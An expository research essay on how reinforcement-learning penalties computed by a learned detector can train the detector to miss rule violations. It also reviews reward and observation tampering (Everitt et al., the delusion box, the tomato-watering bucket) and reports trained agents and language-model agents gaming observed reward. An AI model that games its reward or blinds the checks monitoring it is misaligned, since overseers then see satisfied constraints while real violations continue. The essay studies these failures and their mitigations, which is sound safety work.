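# Gradient pressure on perception modules that decide whether a rule was violated

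## How a penalty can train a system not to see its own violations

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did. An algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters so that later actions earn more reward. Engineers who want the system to keep a rule usually subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it breaks the rule, which requires a way to detect violations. In a simulator, the program can read them directly from the simulated world. A machine on a real street has only its sensors, and a neural network often detects violations from the sensor data. Sometimes that network is part of the same system and keeps learning while the system learns to act. Training can then lower the penalty by changing what the system does, as the engineers intended, or by changing what the network reports.

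Suppose a car must stop at red lights. Its *policy* is the part that chooses actions, in this case whether to go or stop. Its *detector* is the perception module whose output states whether the rule-relevant fact holds. Here, it takes the camera image and returns a probability that the light is red. A *compliance check* takes the detector's output and the action and returns whether, or how badly, the car broke the rule. For example, it can multiply the reported probability of red by one if the car went and by zero if it stopped. The penalty is the check's result times a weight, λ, which sets how much a violation counts against the reward for getting somewhere. That reward is necessary. *RLVP* (2026), which sets out design rules for such penalties, describes an "inaction trap" in which a penalty without a competing reward drives the policy to stop acting at all.

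A *reported violation* is a violation according to the compliance check, and a *true violation* is one that actually occurs. A car that drives through a red light while its detector returns 0.02 commits a true violation but almost no reported one. It receives almost no penalty, because the penalty is calculated from the reported violation.

Some researchers close this gap by giving the check privileged information during training. In *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026), the penalty used to train a navigation policy is computed from full knowledge of the environment, including obstacles, which the planner lacks when it runs. Others keep a learned check but evaluate the policy without relying on it. *TraCeS* (2025) trains a model to identify when a trajectory went wrong, using only accept-or-reject labels on whole trajectories.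 The agent never observes the true cost, but the evaluation uses it to score the finished policy. Without such an outside measurement, a system that fails to detect its violations produces the same records as one that follows the rule.

An agent can also corrupt the report by acting on the world, which is called observation tampering. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), for example, a cleaning agent can cover dirt instead of removing it. In the car example, the change happens inside the network, and the car's driving need not change.

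### Where the gradient can flow

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers written θ. The gradient of a quantity with respect to θ gives the rate at which that quantity changes as each parameter increases. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of an objective and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that improves the objective. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, starts at the objective and works backwards through each operation that produced it. A gradient therefore reaches a module only if an unbroken chain of differentiable operations connects the module to the objective.

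In most reinforcement learning, the reward breaks that chain of derivatives because it depends on events in the world, such as what happens at a road junction, that can't be differentiated. The *policy gradient* avoids this problem. The policy outputs probabilities, the computer samples an action from them, and the algorithm shifts the probability of that action according to the reward that followed. This requires the value of the reward but not a model of how the world produced it.

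In *end-to-end training*, one objective's gradient updates every module, including perception. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) places it at one extreme of robot design, where a single network maps camera images to actions, and contrasts it with modular designs that separate perception from control. A designer who wants a single network can use two simple tools to keep the policy's objective from reshaping perception. A *stop-gradient* passes a value forward unchanged but lets no gradient flow back through it. With *frozen perception*, the designer fixes the perception weights before training the policy.

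*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) builds all of these variants for one crowd-navigation robot, which makes it a convenient dictionary. In the multi-task version the perception module receives the gradient of the reinforcement learning loss as well as that of its own supervised loss, which comes from labelled examples. In the modular version a stop-gradient sits at the input of the networks that choose and evaluate actions, so only the supervised loss updates perception. In the policy-only version perception stays fixed after pre-training. (How the three robots then behaved is a matter for the robot's own section.)

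The placement of a stop-gradient matters as much as its presence. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one in the opposite direction. A small output network, the cost head, learns to predict the cost of each action, and the stop-gradient keeps the cost head's loss from changing the shared layers underneath. This protects the policy's representation from the cost loss, but the policy's loss still trains the shared layers, so the cost head's inputs are not protected from it. Likewise, if a system's compliance check passed gradients back to the detector, a block at the policy's input, as in the modular robot, would leave that second path open.

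### The gradient has two terms

Let x stand for everything the system samples during a run, above all its actions. Let π(x) be the probability of x under the current parameters and R(x, θ) the reward. In textbook reinforcement learning R depends on x alone. Here it depends on θ as well, because the penalty inside R contains the detector's output. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(x) R(x, θ), summed over all x.

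Both factors change when θ changes, so the product rule gives ∇J = Σ R ∇π + Σ π ∇R. Since ∇π equals π ∇log π, each sum is again an average over runs:

∇J = E[R ∇log π] + E[∇R].

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives this for a single random variable and for any network that mixes sampled and deterministic steps. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states it in policy notation as the generalized policy gradient theorem. The expression E[R ∇log π], called the *action term* here, makes rewarded actions more likely, and E[∇R], the *perception term*, changes the reward a given action earns.

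In the car example, a is 1 if the car goes and 0 if it stops, q is the reported probability that the light is red, and r is the reward for going. Then R = ra − λaq, and the perception term is the average of −λa∇q. A step along this term lowers q in the cases where the car went, whatever the light's actual colour. This improves perception when the detector partly mistakes a green light for red, but it trains the detector to misperceive lights that are red. The effect is strongest when the penalty weight λ is large and the car goes often.

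Ordinary policy-gradient code never computes the ∇R term. It stores the reward as a plain number and multiplies it by ∇log π. Zhang and colleagues obtain REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm, as the special case in which the return does not depend directly on the parameters, so that ∇R is zero. Schulman and colleagues likewise hold the costs downstream of a sampled variable constant at their sampled values. Omitting the term is exact when the reward comes from the world, but when it comes from the system's own detector, the algorithm no longer follows the true gradient of its stated objective. This error is lucky, because it acts as a stop-gradient without anyone having to add one.

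### When the pressure comes back

A detector that was protected only by chance loses that protection when someone writes the compliance check as a differentiable loss. People have good reason to write it this way, because training on the loss's derivative is less noisy than trial and error. Schulman and colleagues note that using the derivative directly requires a continuous function and fails for a step function. A check that fires only when q exceeds 0.5 therefore passes no useful gradient back to the detector. Multiplying by q, or replacing the threshold with some other smooth function, makes the rule trainable but also lets the penalty's gradient change the detector.

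A detector can also come under pressure without a differentiable check. Suppose the system samples the report, "red" or "not red", and the training algorithm treats it as one more rewarded output. The theorem of Schulman and colleagues attaches a log-probability term to every sampled variable that the parameters influence directly, which includes the report. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) explains that training reinforces the samples that happened to lead to a lower total cost. "Not red" leads to a lower cost whenever the car goes. The average push on the car detector's raw score is −λpq(1 − q), where p is the probability of going, the same as with a differentiable check. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) uses policy gradient in practice to train two output heads of a vision model, and its training curves track precision and recall alongside the reward.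 Training perception this way is harmless as long as the reward depends on whether the report was right.

Selection can favour a detector that misses violations, even without a gradient. Teams train several copies of a system, or save checkpoints during training, and keep the one with the best score. Suppose one checkpoint runs red lights 80 per cent of the time and its detector returns 0.9 when it does. A second runs them just as often, but its detector returns 0.3. A third has nearly learned to stop, running them 10 per cent of the time with a detector that returns 0.9. With r = 1 and λ = 2, their reported scores are −0.64, 0.32 and −0.08, so the team keeps the second checkpoint. A stop-gradient during training would not have prevented this choice, but sharing one frozen detector among all the candidates would have.

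*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the closest experiment. It used small tasks with a forbidden shortcut, in which the learner could make its future inputs easier by accepting a lower present score. With gradient training alone, learners almost never took the shortcut. The experiment then added population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best fifth, including their parameters. In large populations, the learners often took the shortcut, although the loss had not changed. These learners altered their data but did not misreport violations, so applying the result to detectors is an inference. It seems fairly safe, because population-based training copies high-scoring parameters regardless of why they scored well.

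Two other things can make reported violations differ from true ones, and either can be mistaken for the pressure just described. One is drift in a shared encoder, the early layers that turn an image into features for both the policy and the detector. The action term alters those layers to make rewarded actions more likely, and the detector's readings shift up or down as a side effect. *Falcon Perception-HD* froze the head that predicts object size and passed no gradient through it, yet the entropy of its outputs (a measure of their spread) fell in step with that of the trained heads, because training had changed the features coming in. In that case the drift was an improvement. Freezing a detector's last layer therefore does not freeze its perception. A head that keeps learning from real outcomes can adapt to the changing features, as the cost head in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context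 Reinforcement Learning* does by regression on the cost of the executed action. Without such a correction the drift remains, but it has no built-in bias towards missing violations.

A policy can also find the mistakes a detector already makes. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain the statistical reason in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If a cost estimate is right on average but has random errors, a policy that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost will tend to pick one whose cost is underestimated. The estimate for the chosen action therefore falls below the true minimum on average. They confirmed the bias by running the current policy for 100 episodes and comparing the real cost with the estimate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning about policies that maximise a learned reward. Freezing the perception module doesn't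 prevent this, because its existing errors remain and the policy moves towards them.

### A red light in numbers

A small example shows the two updates competing. It is the author's own arithmetic and no one's experiment. The light is truly red. The car goes with probability p, and its detector reports red with probability q. Training maximises

r p − λ q p + μ log q.

The first two pieces are the expected reward with the penalty taken off. The piece μ log q is ordinary supervised learning: a label says "red", and the detector earns more the more probability it puts on that label, with a weight μ. Networks do not output probabilities directly. They output a raw score, the logit, which a standard S-shaped curve turns into a number between 0 and 1; the slope of that curve is p(1 − p) for the policy and q(1 − q) for the detector. By the chain rule,

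gradient on the policy's logit = p(1 − p)(r − λq),

gradient on the detector's logit = (1 − q)(μ − λpq).

The policy's gradient comes entirely from the action term, which makes the car less likely to go as long as the expected penalty λq exceeds the reward r. In the detector's gradient, the label term pushes q up with strength μ(1 − q), and the perception term pushes it down with strength λpq(1 − q). They balance at q = μ/(λp). If that value is below 1, the detector settles there, below the true value of 1. If it is 1 or more, q climbs towards 1.

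If r = 1, λ = 2, μ = 0.5 and p starts at 0.8, the detector's resting point at that p is 0.5/1.6, or about 0.31. Going benefits the policy when q is below 0.5.

If the detector starts out fairly confident, with q = 0.9, the gradient on the policy's logit is 0.16 × (1 − 1.8) = −0.128, and the gradient on the detector's logit is 0.1 × (0.5 − 1.44) = −0.094. Both logits fall, the policy's faster. With equal step sizes of 1, the reported probability of red drops to about 0.76 after fifteen steps, by which time the car goes only a third of the time. The car now goes too rarely for the penalty to outweigh the label, so q rises back towards 1 while p shrinks towards 0, and the car learns to stop.

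Suppose instead that the detector starts out unsure, at q = 0.6. The policy's gradient is 0.16 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.032, and the detector's is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.96) = −0.184, nearly six times as large. After three steps q has dropped below 0.5, while p is still 0.79. From then on, the estimated penalty for going is smaller than the reward. The car ends up always going, and the detector settles at q = 0.25 even though the light is red.

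The runs differ only in how sure the detector was at the start, which suggests that uncertain detections are lost first. An unsure detector sits on the steep part of the S-curve, where a small change in its score changes its report a lot, and an unsure report also pushes the policy only weakly toward stopping. Even a fairly sure detection can be lost. With p starting at 0.8 and unit steps, the system ends up going if q starts at 0.85 and stopping if q starts at 0.86. On a real road, detections of distant, dazzling or half-hidden lights would presumably be the most vulnerable.

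Put a stop-gradient on the detector's output where it enters the penalty, and the detector's gradient becomes μ(1 − q), which is positive everywhere. The report rises towards 1 from any start, and the policy, which still feels the full penalty, learns to stop. Frozen perception behaves differently again, since it keeps whatever q it began with:

| Detector starts at | Gradient open | Stop-gradient on the detector | Frozen perception |
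|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9 | stops | stops | stops |
| q = 0.6 | always goes, q near 0.25 | stops | stops |
| q = 0.4 | always goes, q near 0.25 | stops | always goes, q stays 0.4 |

Freezing the detector prevents the penalty from degrading it, but also preserves any errors it already has. If labels are available, a stop-gradient on the penalty lets training on those labels continue to correct the errors.

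Without any block, the detector becomes accurate from every starting point if the label strength μ is at least λ. Neither p nor q can exceed 1, so λpq cannot exceed λ, and the detector's gradient never turns negative. In this example, the weaker condition that μ is above r is enough to make the car stop eventually, because although the detector's report may fall for a while, the remaining penalty is large enough. In scenes without labels, μ is zero, and the detector's report on a car that keeps going falls to 0 unless the detector carries over what it learned from labelled scenes.

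Raising λ, the obvious response to a car that runs red lights, does not help once the detector has settled. The effective penalty on the policy is λq, which equals μ/p at the resting point whatever the value of λ, so doubling λ halves q, the reported probability of red.

### When the penalty weight follows the reports

Few designers choose λ by hand. The usual method fixes a limit d on the average violation and lets the weight find its own level, rising when violations exceed the limit and falling when they are under it:

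λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ − d)),

where Ĵ is an estimate of current violations and η a small step size. The weight goes by the name of a Lagrange multiplier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this is what control engineers call integral control, a correction that accumulates past error, and that it makes cost and weight oscillate during training.

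The rule gets information about the world only through Ĵ. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, as long as the weight stays below its upper cap, the average of Ĵ over many updates can exceed the limit by at most a margin that shrinks with time. The paper adds that this result covers only the statistic supplied to the controller. If that statistic counts reported violations, the guarantee applies only to reported violations. Wu and colleagues point out that when the true cost is above the limit but the estimate is below it, the weight moves in the wrong direction.

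In the red-light example (still the author's arithmetic), the car that always goes starts with q = 0.25 and λ = 2, and reported violations are 0.25 per light. The weight λ now adapts slowly to reported violations. With a limit of 0.3, the car appears to be within the limit, so λ falls and settles at 1.67, with q at 0.30. If the limit is tightened to 0.1, λ rises to 5 and q drops to 0.10. In both cases the car runs every red light, but reported violations settle exactly at the limit, so a monitoring screen would show the constraint as satisfied.

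There is published evidence that a biased estimate distorts the penalty weight, but none of it comes from gradient pressure on a detector. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots from camera images and at first set the weight using their safety critic, a network that predicts future cost. The critic's bias prevented the robots from learning safe policies, and standard corrections did not remove it. They then set the weight using the actual cost of each training episode, which they found stable at a low enough learning rate. They attribute the bias to the robots' restricted view, the use of old data and the critic's learning from its own predictions.

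*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) tests the same choice directly. Its agents practise inside a world model, a learned simulator that also predicts cost. Over the 14 steps that the agents imagine, the model under-predicted real cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in the two settings the paper highlights. On a StarCraft battle of eight units against eight, with a limit of zero casualties, the penalty weight reached 0.22 when it followed imagined cost and 0.54 when it followed measured cost. Teams trained with imagined cost lost 2.49 units per battle, compared with 2.05 for those trained with measured cost, and both won equally often. The weights clearly differ, but the difference in casualties is uncertain because there were only three runs on each side and the spreads, about 0.4 each, overlap. The world model's parameters stayed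 fixed while the policy trained on its predictions, so the lower weight came from ordinary model error. A detector under pressure from the penalty would add a consistent bias towards missing violations.

An estimate of violations can keep the penalty weight high as well as low. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of building heating, episodes could begin with rooms already outside the comfort range, so every policy incurred some violation. The weight rose to its cap of 100 in all ten runs. In other cases, a learned signal has little effect. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) added a term from an image-and-text model to the weight's update and found a negligible effect on the weight. Removing the term changed the final cost from 40.2 to 40.7, but three runs per arm are too few to establish much either way.

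Updating the penalty weight from true violations, as Hogewind and colleagues and Shmueli and Shperberg do, corrects the weight but not the detector. In the red-light example, the weight λ then rises for as long as the car keeps going. If it rises slowly enough for the detector to adjust, q shrinks as λ grows and their product stays close to 0.5, half the reward for going, so the car never stops and the weight grows without limit. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a similar one-step problem in which the cost model fails to detect an unsafe action. The weight diverges and the policy stays unsafe, because nothing in its gradient pushes it towards lower cost. Their cost model has this flaw from the start, whereas the car's detector acquires it in training. With a stop-gradient on the detector, the label pushes q back towards 1, and the rising weight then increases the penalty.

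## A gridworld agent that can alter its own observations

The car in the red-light example misreports without interfering with the traffic light or its own camera. Researchers first studied a more literal version of the problem, in which an agent acts on the world so that its reward is based on false information. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyze this version in detail in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They define *reward tampering* as improper influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number. It can also leave that program unchanged and falsify its input, which is observation tampering (they call it RF-input tampering, where RF stands for reward function). In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its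 GPS receiver, uses the bug to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

### Rocks, diamonds and fake diamonds

The running example is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Some cells hold rocks or diamonds, which the agent pushes by walking into them from an adjacent cell. In the basic version, the reward at each time step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. This reward is computed from the actual board, so the agent can raise it only by moving real objects.

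To make observation tampering possible, Everitt and colleagues restrict the view to the four cells above and to the right of the agent and change the reward function to count the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Two special tiles in the bottom row of the board alter what the agent sees. Stepping on one adds a fake diamond to one of the four cells in view, and stepping on the other adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in the same part of the view wherever the agent goes. An attempt to add a fifth fake clears them all.

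The board has one real diamond. The intended solution is for the agent to move one step up, move right to push the diamond into the goal area, and stop. However, the agent maximises observed reward by stepping on the fake-diamond tile until all four cells in its view show a diamond, then walking to the goal area, where the fakes count.

Whether this yields more reward than pushing the real diamond depends on how long the episode lasts. By this report's rough count from the layout, the four fakes take eight moves if the agent must step off the tile between visits, and the walk to the goal area takes three to five more. If the goal area fills the view, the agent then observes four diamonds per step. An agent that pushes the real diamond has observed one per step since its second move. The tampering agent's total overtakes the other agent's by about the sixteenth step, but in a ten-step episode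 pushing the real diamond yields more.

Everitt and colleagues define observation tampering as changing the relationship between the observation and the task-relevant features of the world beyond its intended range. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but that change is within the intended range. The words "task-relevant" are needed because when an agent holds a picture in front of its camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but no longer shows where the diamonds are. The definition also excludes ordinary gaming of a badly written reward. A car that avoids a red light by cutting through a petrol station exploits a gap in the rule, but its view of the light is accurate.

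The reward function in this gridworld is a fixed program outside the agent's network. No gradient passes through it, and the agent has no learned detector that a gradient could change. Everitt and colleagues derive the tampering from what an optimal agent would do. They report no training runs in this gridworld and list experiments as an important next step.

On a different board, the agent can tamper with the reward function itself. Two tiles set the rewards for diamonds and rocks, each either +1 or −1, and the agent flips a tile's value by standing on it. Visiting another tile, which represents the user, sets the rewards to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start, the reward function wrongly favours rocks. An optimal standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects all the diamonds and rocks.

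In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in which the agent judges every imagined future by its current reward function, so that flipping a number gains nothing in itself. The designer must still choose how the agent plans when its reward function may change later. A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) plans for the change. Because its actions after the change would work against its current reward function, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current reward function will stay in force. It has no reason to avoid the user or flip the tiles, and in this example it collects diamonds as intended. The same two designs reappear below, with the agent's model of the world in place of its reward function.

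### What a causal influence diagram can prove

Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to look for tampering incentives. Squares stand for the agent's actions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may affect Y, and a dotted arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it acts. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) defines a *directed path* as a path whose arrows all point the same way.

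An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. This requires a directed path from one of the agent's actions, through the event, to a reward.

In the gridworld, let A be the action, S the hidden state of the board, O the observation and R the reward. Let Θ be the observation function, which fixes how the board appears in the view, so that O = O(S; Θ). Numbers mark the time step. The tampering path is

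A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂.

When the agent steps on the fake-diamond tile, a fake diamond appears in its view at the next time step. The reward function counts this diamond if it falls on the goal area. In the intended path, A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂, the agent pushes a real diamond, which then appears in the view. Both paths reach the reward through the same observation, so a reward function that uses only the latest view cannot distinguish them.

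An arrow in the diagram allows one variable to influence another but doesn't guarantee it. The probabilities may ignore the variable the arrow comes from, as they would if the fake-diamond tile did nothing. Tampering would also be pointless if the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state. A directed path therefore can't prove that an incentive exists. In a ten-step episode, for example, the tampering path exists, but the agent gains nothing by tampering. If no directed path runs from an action through the observation function to a reward, however, the agent can't gain by tampering, whatever the probabilities are. This proof depends on the diagram being correct, because every missing arrow is an assumption about the world. If the designer forgets an arrow, the proof doesn't apply to the real system.

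Claim 6 of the paper stays within this limit. It states that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function.

### Rewards that read histories or beliefs

Two remedies change the reward function's input. One, in Claim 7, is a history-based reward function, which takes in every past observation and action instead of only the latest observation. If some deterministic policy reliably completes the task, then some history-based reward function avoids the tampering problem, because it can give reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. On the diamond board, it would reward an agent that moves up, moves right and stops. The assumption that such a policy exists is weak, but in a random or unfamiliar world it requires the observations to carry some information about the task.

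Everitt and colleagues concede that such a reward function is close to useless, since anyone able to write it could program the policy directly. A practical version would have to recognise a finished task however the agent got there, which is hard when the agent can influence what the history shows. A compliance check could still use part of the idea by examining the sequence of reports. If a detector reports red for three seconds and the report vanishes just as the car pulls away, with no green in between, the sequence is suspicious even if each report is plausible on its own. This check would miss a detector that never reports red.

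The other remedy bases the reward on what the agent believes. Many agents that plan have a *predictive model*, which forecasts future observations, and a *belief state*, which summarises the past to help make those forecasts. On the diamond board, the belief state might give the probability that each cell holds a diamond. A belief-based reward function uses those probabilities instead of the view, so observations matter only because they keep the beliefs accurate.

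This helps if the agent's beliefs still track the real diamonds after fakes fill its view. According to Everitt and colleagues, they can, because the view starts out clean and can become clean again. The agent can record where the diamonds are at the start, and attempting a fifth fake later clears the lens. A predictive model that had lost track of the real diamonds would then make wrong forecasts, so training it to forecast observations favors keeping their positions.

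The idea comes from Bill Hibbard. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, observes that his dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but that he still judged their happiness from his mental model of the house. He proposes that an agent should first infer a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations, and then compute utility from the model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z), summed over z.

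Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden internal states. The utility of what the agent has observed is thus an average over these possible histories, weighted by each one's probability under the model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats the definition. The definition requires the designer to describe the things that matter, such as particular people and their health, before the agent has learned any model that contains them. Hibbard notes that the agent fails if nothing in the learned model matches the description. He supports the proposal with two examples but gives no general proof.

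Everitt and colleagues replace the examples with conditions. They first note that two predictive models can encode the same belief differently. One might represent 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches from one model to the other while the reward function stays the same, the function will reward the opposite behaviour although nothing in the world has changed.

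Under Claim 8, an agent that plans for changes to its predictive model may have an instrumental goal to preserve the model, because a later model could lead it to act against what it now counts as success. Updating the reward function to match each new model would serve the agent equally well. Under Claim 9, an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model if it plans as if the current one will stay in use, since no directed path leads from its present action through a future model to the reward it is now maximising.

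Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is *private*, meaning that the model and its beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions. A car that displays its detections on an outside screen, so that pedestrians know whether it has seen them, breaks the privacy assumption. Changing the model would change the display, which would change where people walk and could therefore change the reward.

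Belief-based rewards need more than Claim 9 to be safe. The reward function must also correctly infer from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete. If it misreads some belief states, the agent can earn reward by getting into those states without tampering with its predictive model. The beliefs must also contain the relevant information, and they can contain no more than the history does. If the observations never reveal whether a diamond has reached the goal, no reward function can determine this from the beliefs.

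Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, acknowledges that his proposal needs an accurate world model. He writes that an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer has a simpler problem than self-deception. That is a fair reply if the model is inaccurate by accident, but it is less reassuring if the same training that improves the agent's behaviour also makes the model inaccurate.

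### What a false view costs the agent

If the gridworld agent puts fake diamonds over all four visible cells, it can no longer see where the real objects are. Everitt and colleagues remark that the incentive to tamper is therefore weaker when the agent and the reward function share one observation. In the diagram, the observation affects reward by a second route, O → A → R, because the agent uses it to choose its next action. When the reward function has its own observation, the agent can falsify that one without blocking its own view, so the net incentive to tamper is stronger.

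The thought experiment that started this literature contains both situations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, which lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. At each step, the agent's action includes a small program that converts the environment's true observation into the one the agent receives. At first the program changes nothing. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box.

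A reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to set its reward to 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Trying the box is worth more than P, and not trying it is worth less than P r̄ + (1 − P), because the reward cannot exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent therefore tries the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. This threshold is two-thirds for r̄ = 0.5 and falls towards one-half as r̄ approaches zero, so an agent that does badly at its real task needs less evidence that the box exists before trying it.

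A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a pattern in its observations, also uses the box, to produce that pattern. A prediction-seeking agent, which is scored on how well it forecasts its inputs, uses the box to replace its observations of the world with a sequence that is easy to forecast. A knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations that rule out false theories of its environment, does not use the box consistently, because it learns little from observations it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments, most of which are not full proofs.

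When the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents falsify their inputs, they lose accurate information about the world. The reinforcement-learning agent's observation has two parts, the reward and everything else, and the agent overwrites only the reward. It still receives accurate information about the world, which it can use to protect this arrangement.

A detector head that serves only the compliance check resembles that reward channel. Suppose the car's network computes features from the camera image, the policy steers by those features, and a separate head uses them to compute whether the light is red for the check. If the head starts to output 0.02 at every red light, the car can drive as before. The false output doesn't make the driving worse, so driving losses don't correct it. If the policy instead uses the head's output to decide when to brake, a missed red light sends the car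 into crossing traffic, and the resulting losses push the output back up.

The red-light example shows how much protection this gives (again by the author's own arithmetic). Keep the reported probability q, the reward r and the penalty weight λ as before, and let c be the expected loss from crashes when the car runs the light. With a separate head, the probability p of going does not depend on q, so the expected reward changes with q at a rate of −λp, which is never positive, however dangerous the junction is.

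Now suppose the policy depends on the report, so that the agent goes with probability 1 − q. The expected reward becomes (1 − q)(r − c − λq). With r = 1 and λ = 2, its slope in q is c − 3 + 4q. If c is at least 3, the slope is positive for every q above zero, and q rises to 1, the correct report for a red light. If c is 2, the slope is positive only when q is above 0.25, so a detector that starts lower still learns to miss the red light. If c is 0, the turning point is 0.75 whether the light is red or green, because the reward no longer depends on the real colour.

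Sharing the detector therefore helps only to the extent that training includes the consequences of running a real red light. A simulator without cross traffic would include none. The correction also depends on gradients passing back through the policy's use of the detector's report, so a stop-gradient at the policy's input would remove the correction while the penalty continued to push the detector's output down.

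The distinction between robustness and specification problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) explains the difference. Robustness problems make the reward harder to earn, so an agent that maximises reward has an incentive to overcome them. In specification problems, the reward itself differs from what the designer wants, and the agent has no incentive to correct it. A detector that the policy needs for driving is partly a robustness problem, while one used only for compliance is purely a specification problem.

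### Trained agents and the bucket

In the same work, Leike and colleagues test whether trained agents tamper with their own observations, using an environment developed from a suggestion by Toby Ord. An agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their tiles. At each time step, every watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out, and the agent receives a reward for the number of plants that look watered. When the agent stands on one particular cell, a bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered to it, although the plants have not changed. A separate *performance function*, which the agent never receives, counts the plants that really are watered.

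Two kinds of agent, A2C and Rainbow, trained for a million time steps. A2C uses a policy gradient, and Rainbow learns to estimate the value of each action. Both learned to modify their observations instead of watering the plants, earning high reward and a poor performance score. The averages cover 15 of 20 runs, leaving out the worst-performing quarter to reduce variance. If "worst" meant lowest reward, this would favour runs that found the bucket, so the result is better evidence that such agents can learn the trick than of how often they do.

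In this experiment, the environment's program computes the reward from the altered view and returns it as a plain number, so training changes the networks only through the actions they choose. The difference between reward and performance measures a false view created by the bucket. Nothing suggests that the networks learned to misread the images they received.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the test with four language models, which received the board as text. They ran each model for 100 episodes of at most 50 steps, without training it on the task. They roughly estimate the maximum scores as 55 for the observed reward and 15 for the hidden reward, which counts real watering.

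| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

A gap between the columns implies that the model spent time in the bucket cell. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps of the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observation channel, and the numbers support little more than that. The prompts did not describe the objective or the reward, so a model may have entered the unexplained cell without knowing that it would earn points there. No model came close to the 55 points available to an agent that stays in the bucket cell. The one model with no gap also watered poorly, so its matching scores don't show that it behaved well in general.

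Their reinforcement learning experiments did not include the tomato board, but they show how much this kind of failure depends on what an agent happens to try. In a boat race that rewards crossing arrow tiles, trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped back and forth over a single arrow. Their observed reward reached about 22, while the hidden reward, which measures progress around the track, ended near zero. No complete lap was ever sampled during training, so there was no better behavior to reinforce.

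### From actions to gradients

All of these analyses concern what an agent can gain by acting. Training updates are made by the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, rather than by the agent. They change the detector directly and require no planning or foresight from the agent. Training can therefore distort an agent's perception even if the agent has no incentive to tamper with it.

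The agent in Claim 9 shows this most clearly. Suppose it stands still on the diamond board, with no diamond in the goal area, and its predictive model gives a probability b that one is there. The reward function correctly reads b as a probability and pays b. Ordinary training on observations contributes μ log(1 − b), which is highest when b is zero, as it should be. If a designer also lets the reward's gradient into the predictive model, the total gradient on b's logit is

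b(1 − b) − μb = b(1 − b − μ).

With μ = 0.5, the belief settles at 0.5, and the agent collects half the reward for a diamond that does not exist. With μ at 1 or above, the belief falls to zero. This arithmetic is also the author's. The reward function is fixed, the predictive model is private and the agent has done nothing, so the conditions of Claim 9 hold throughout.

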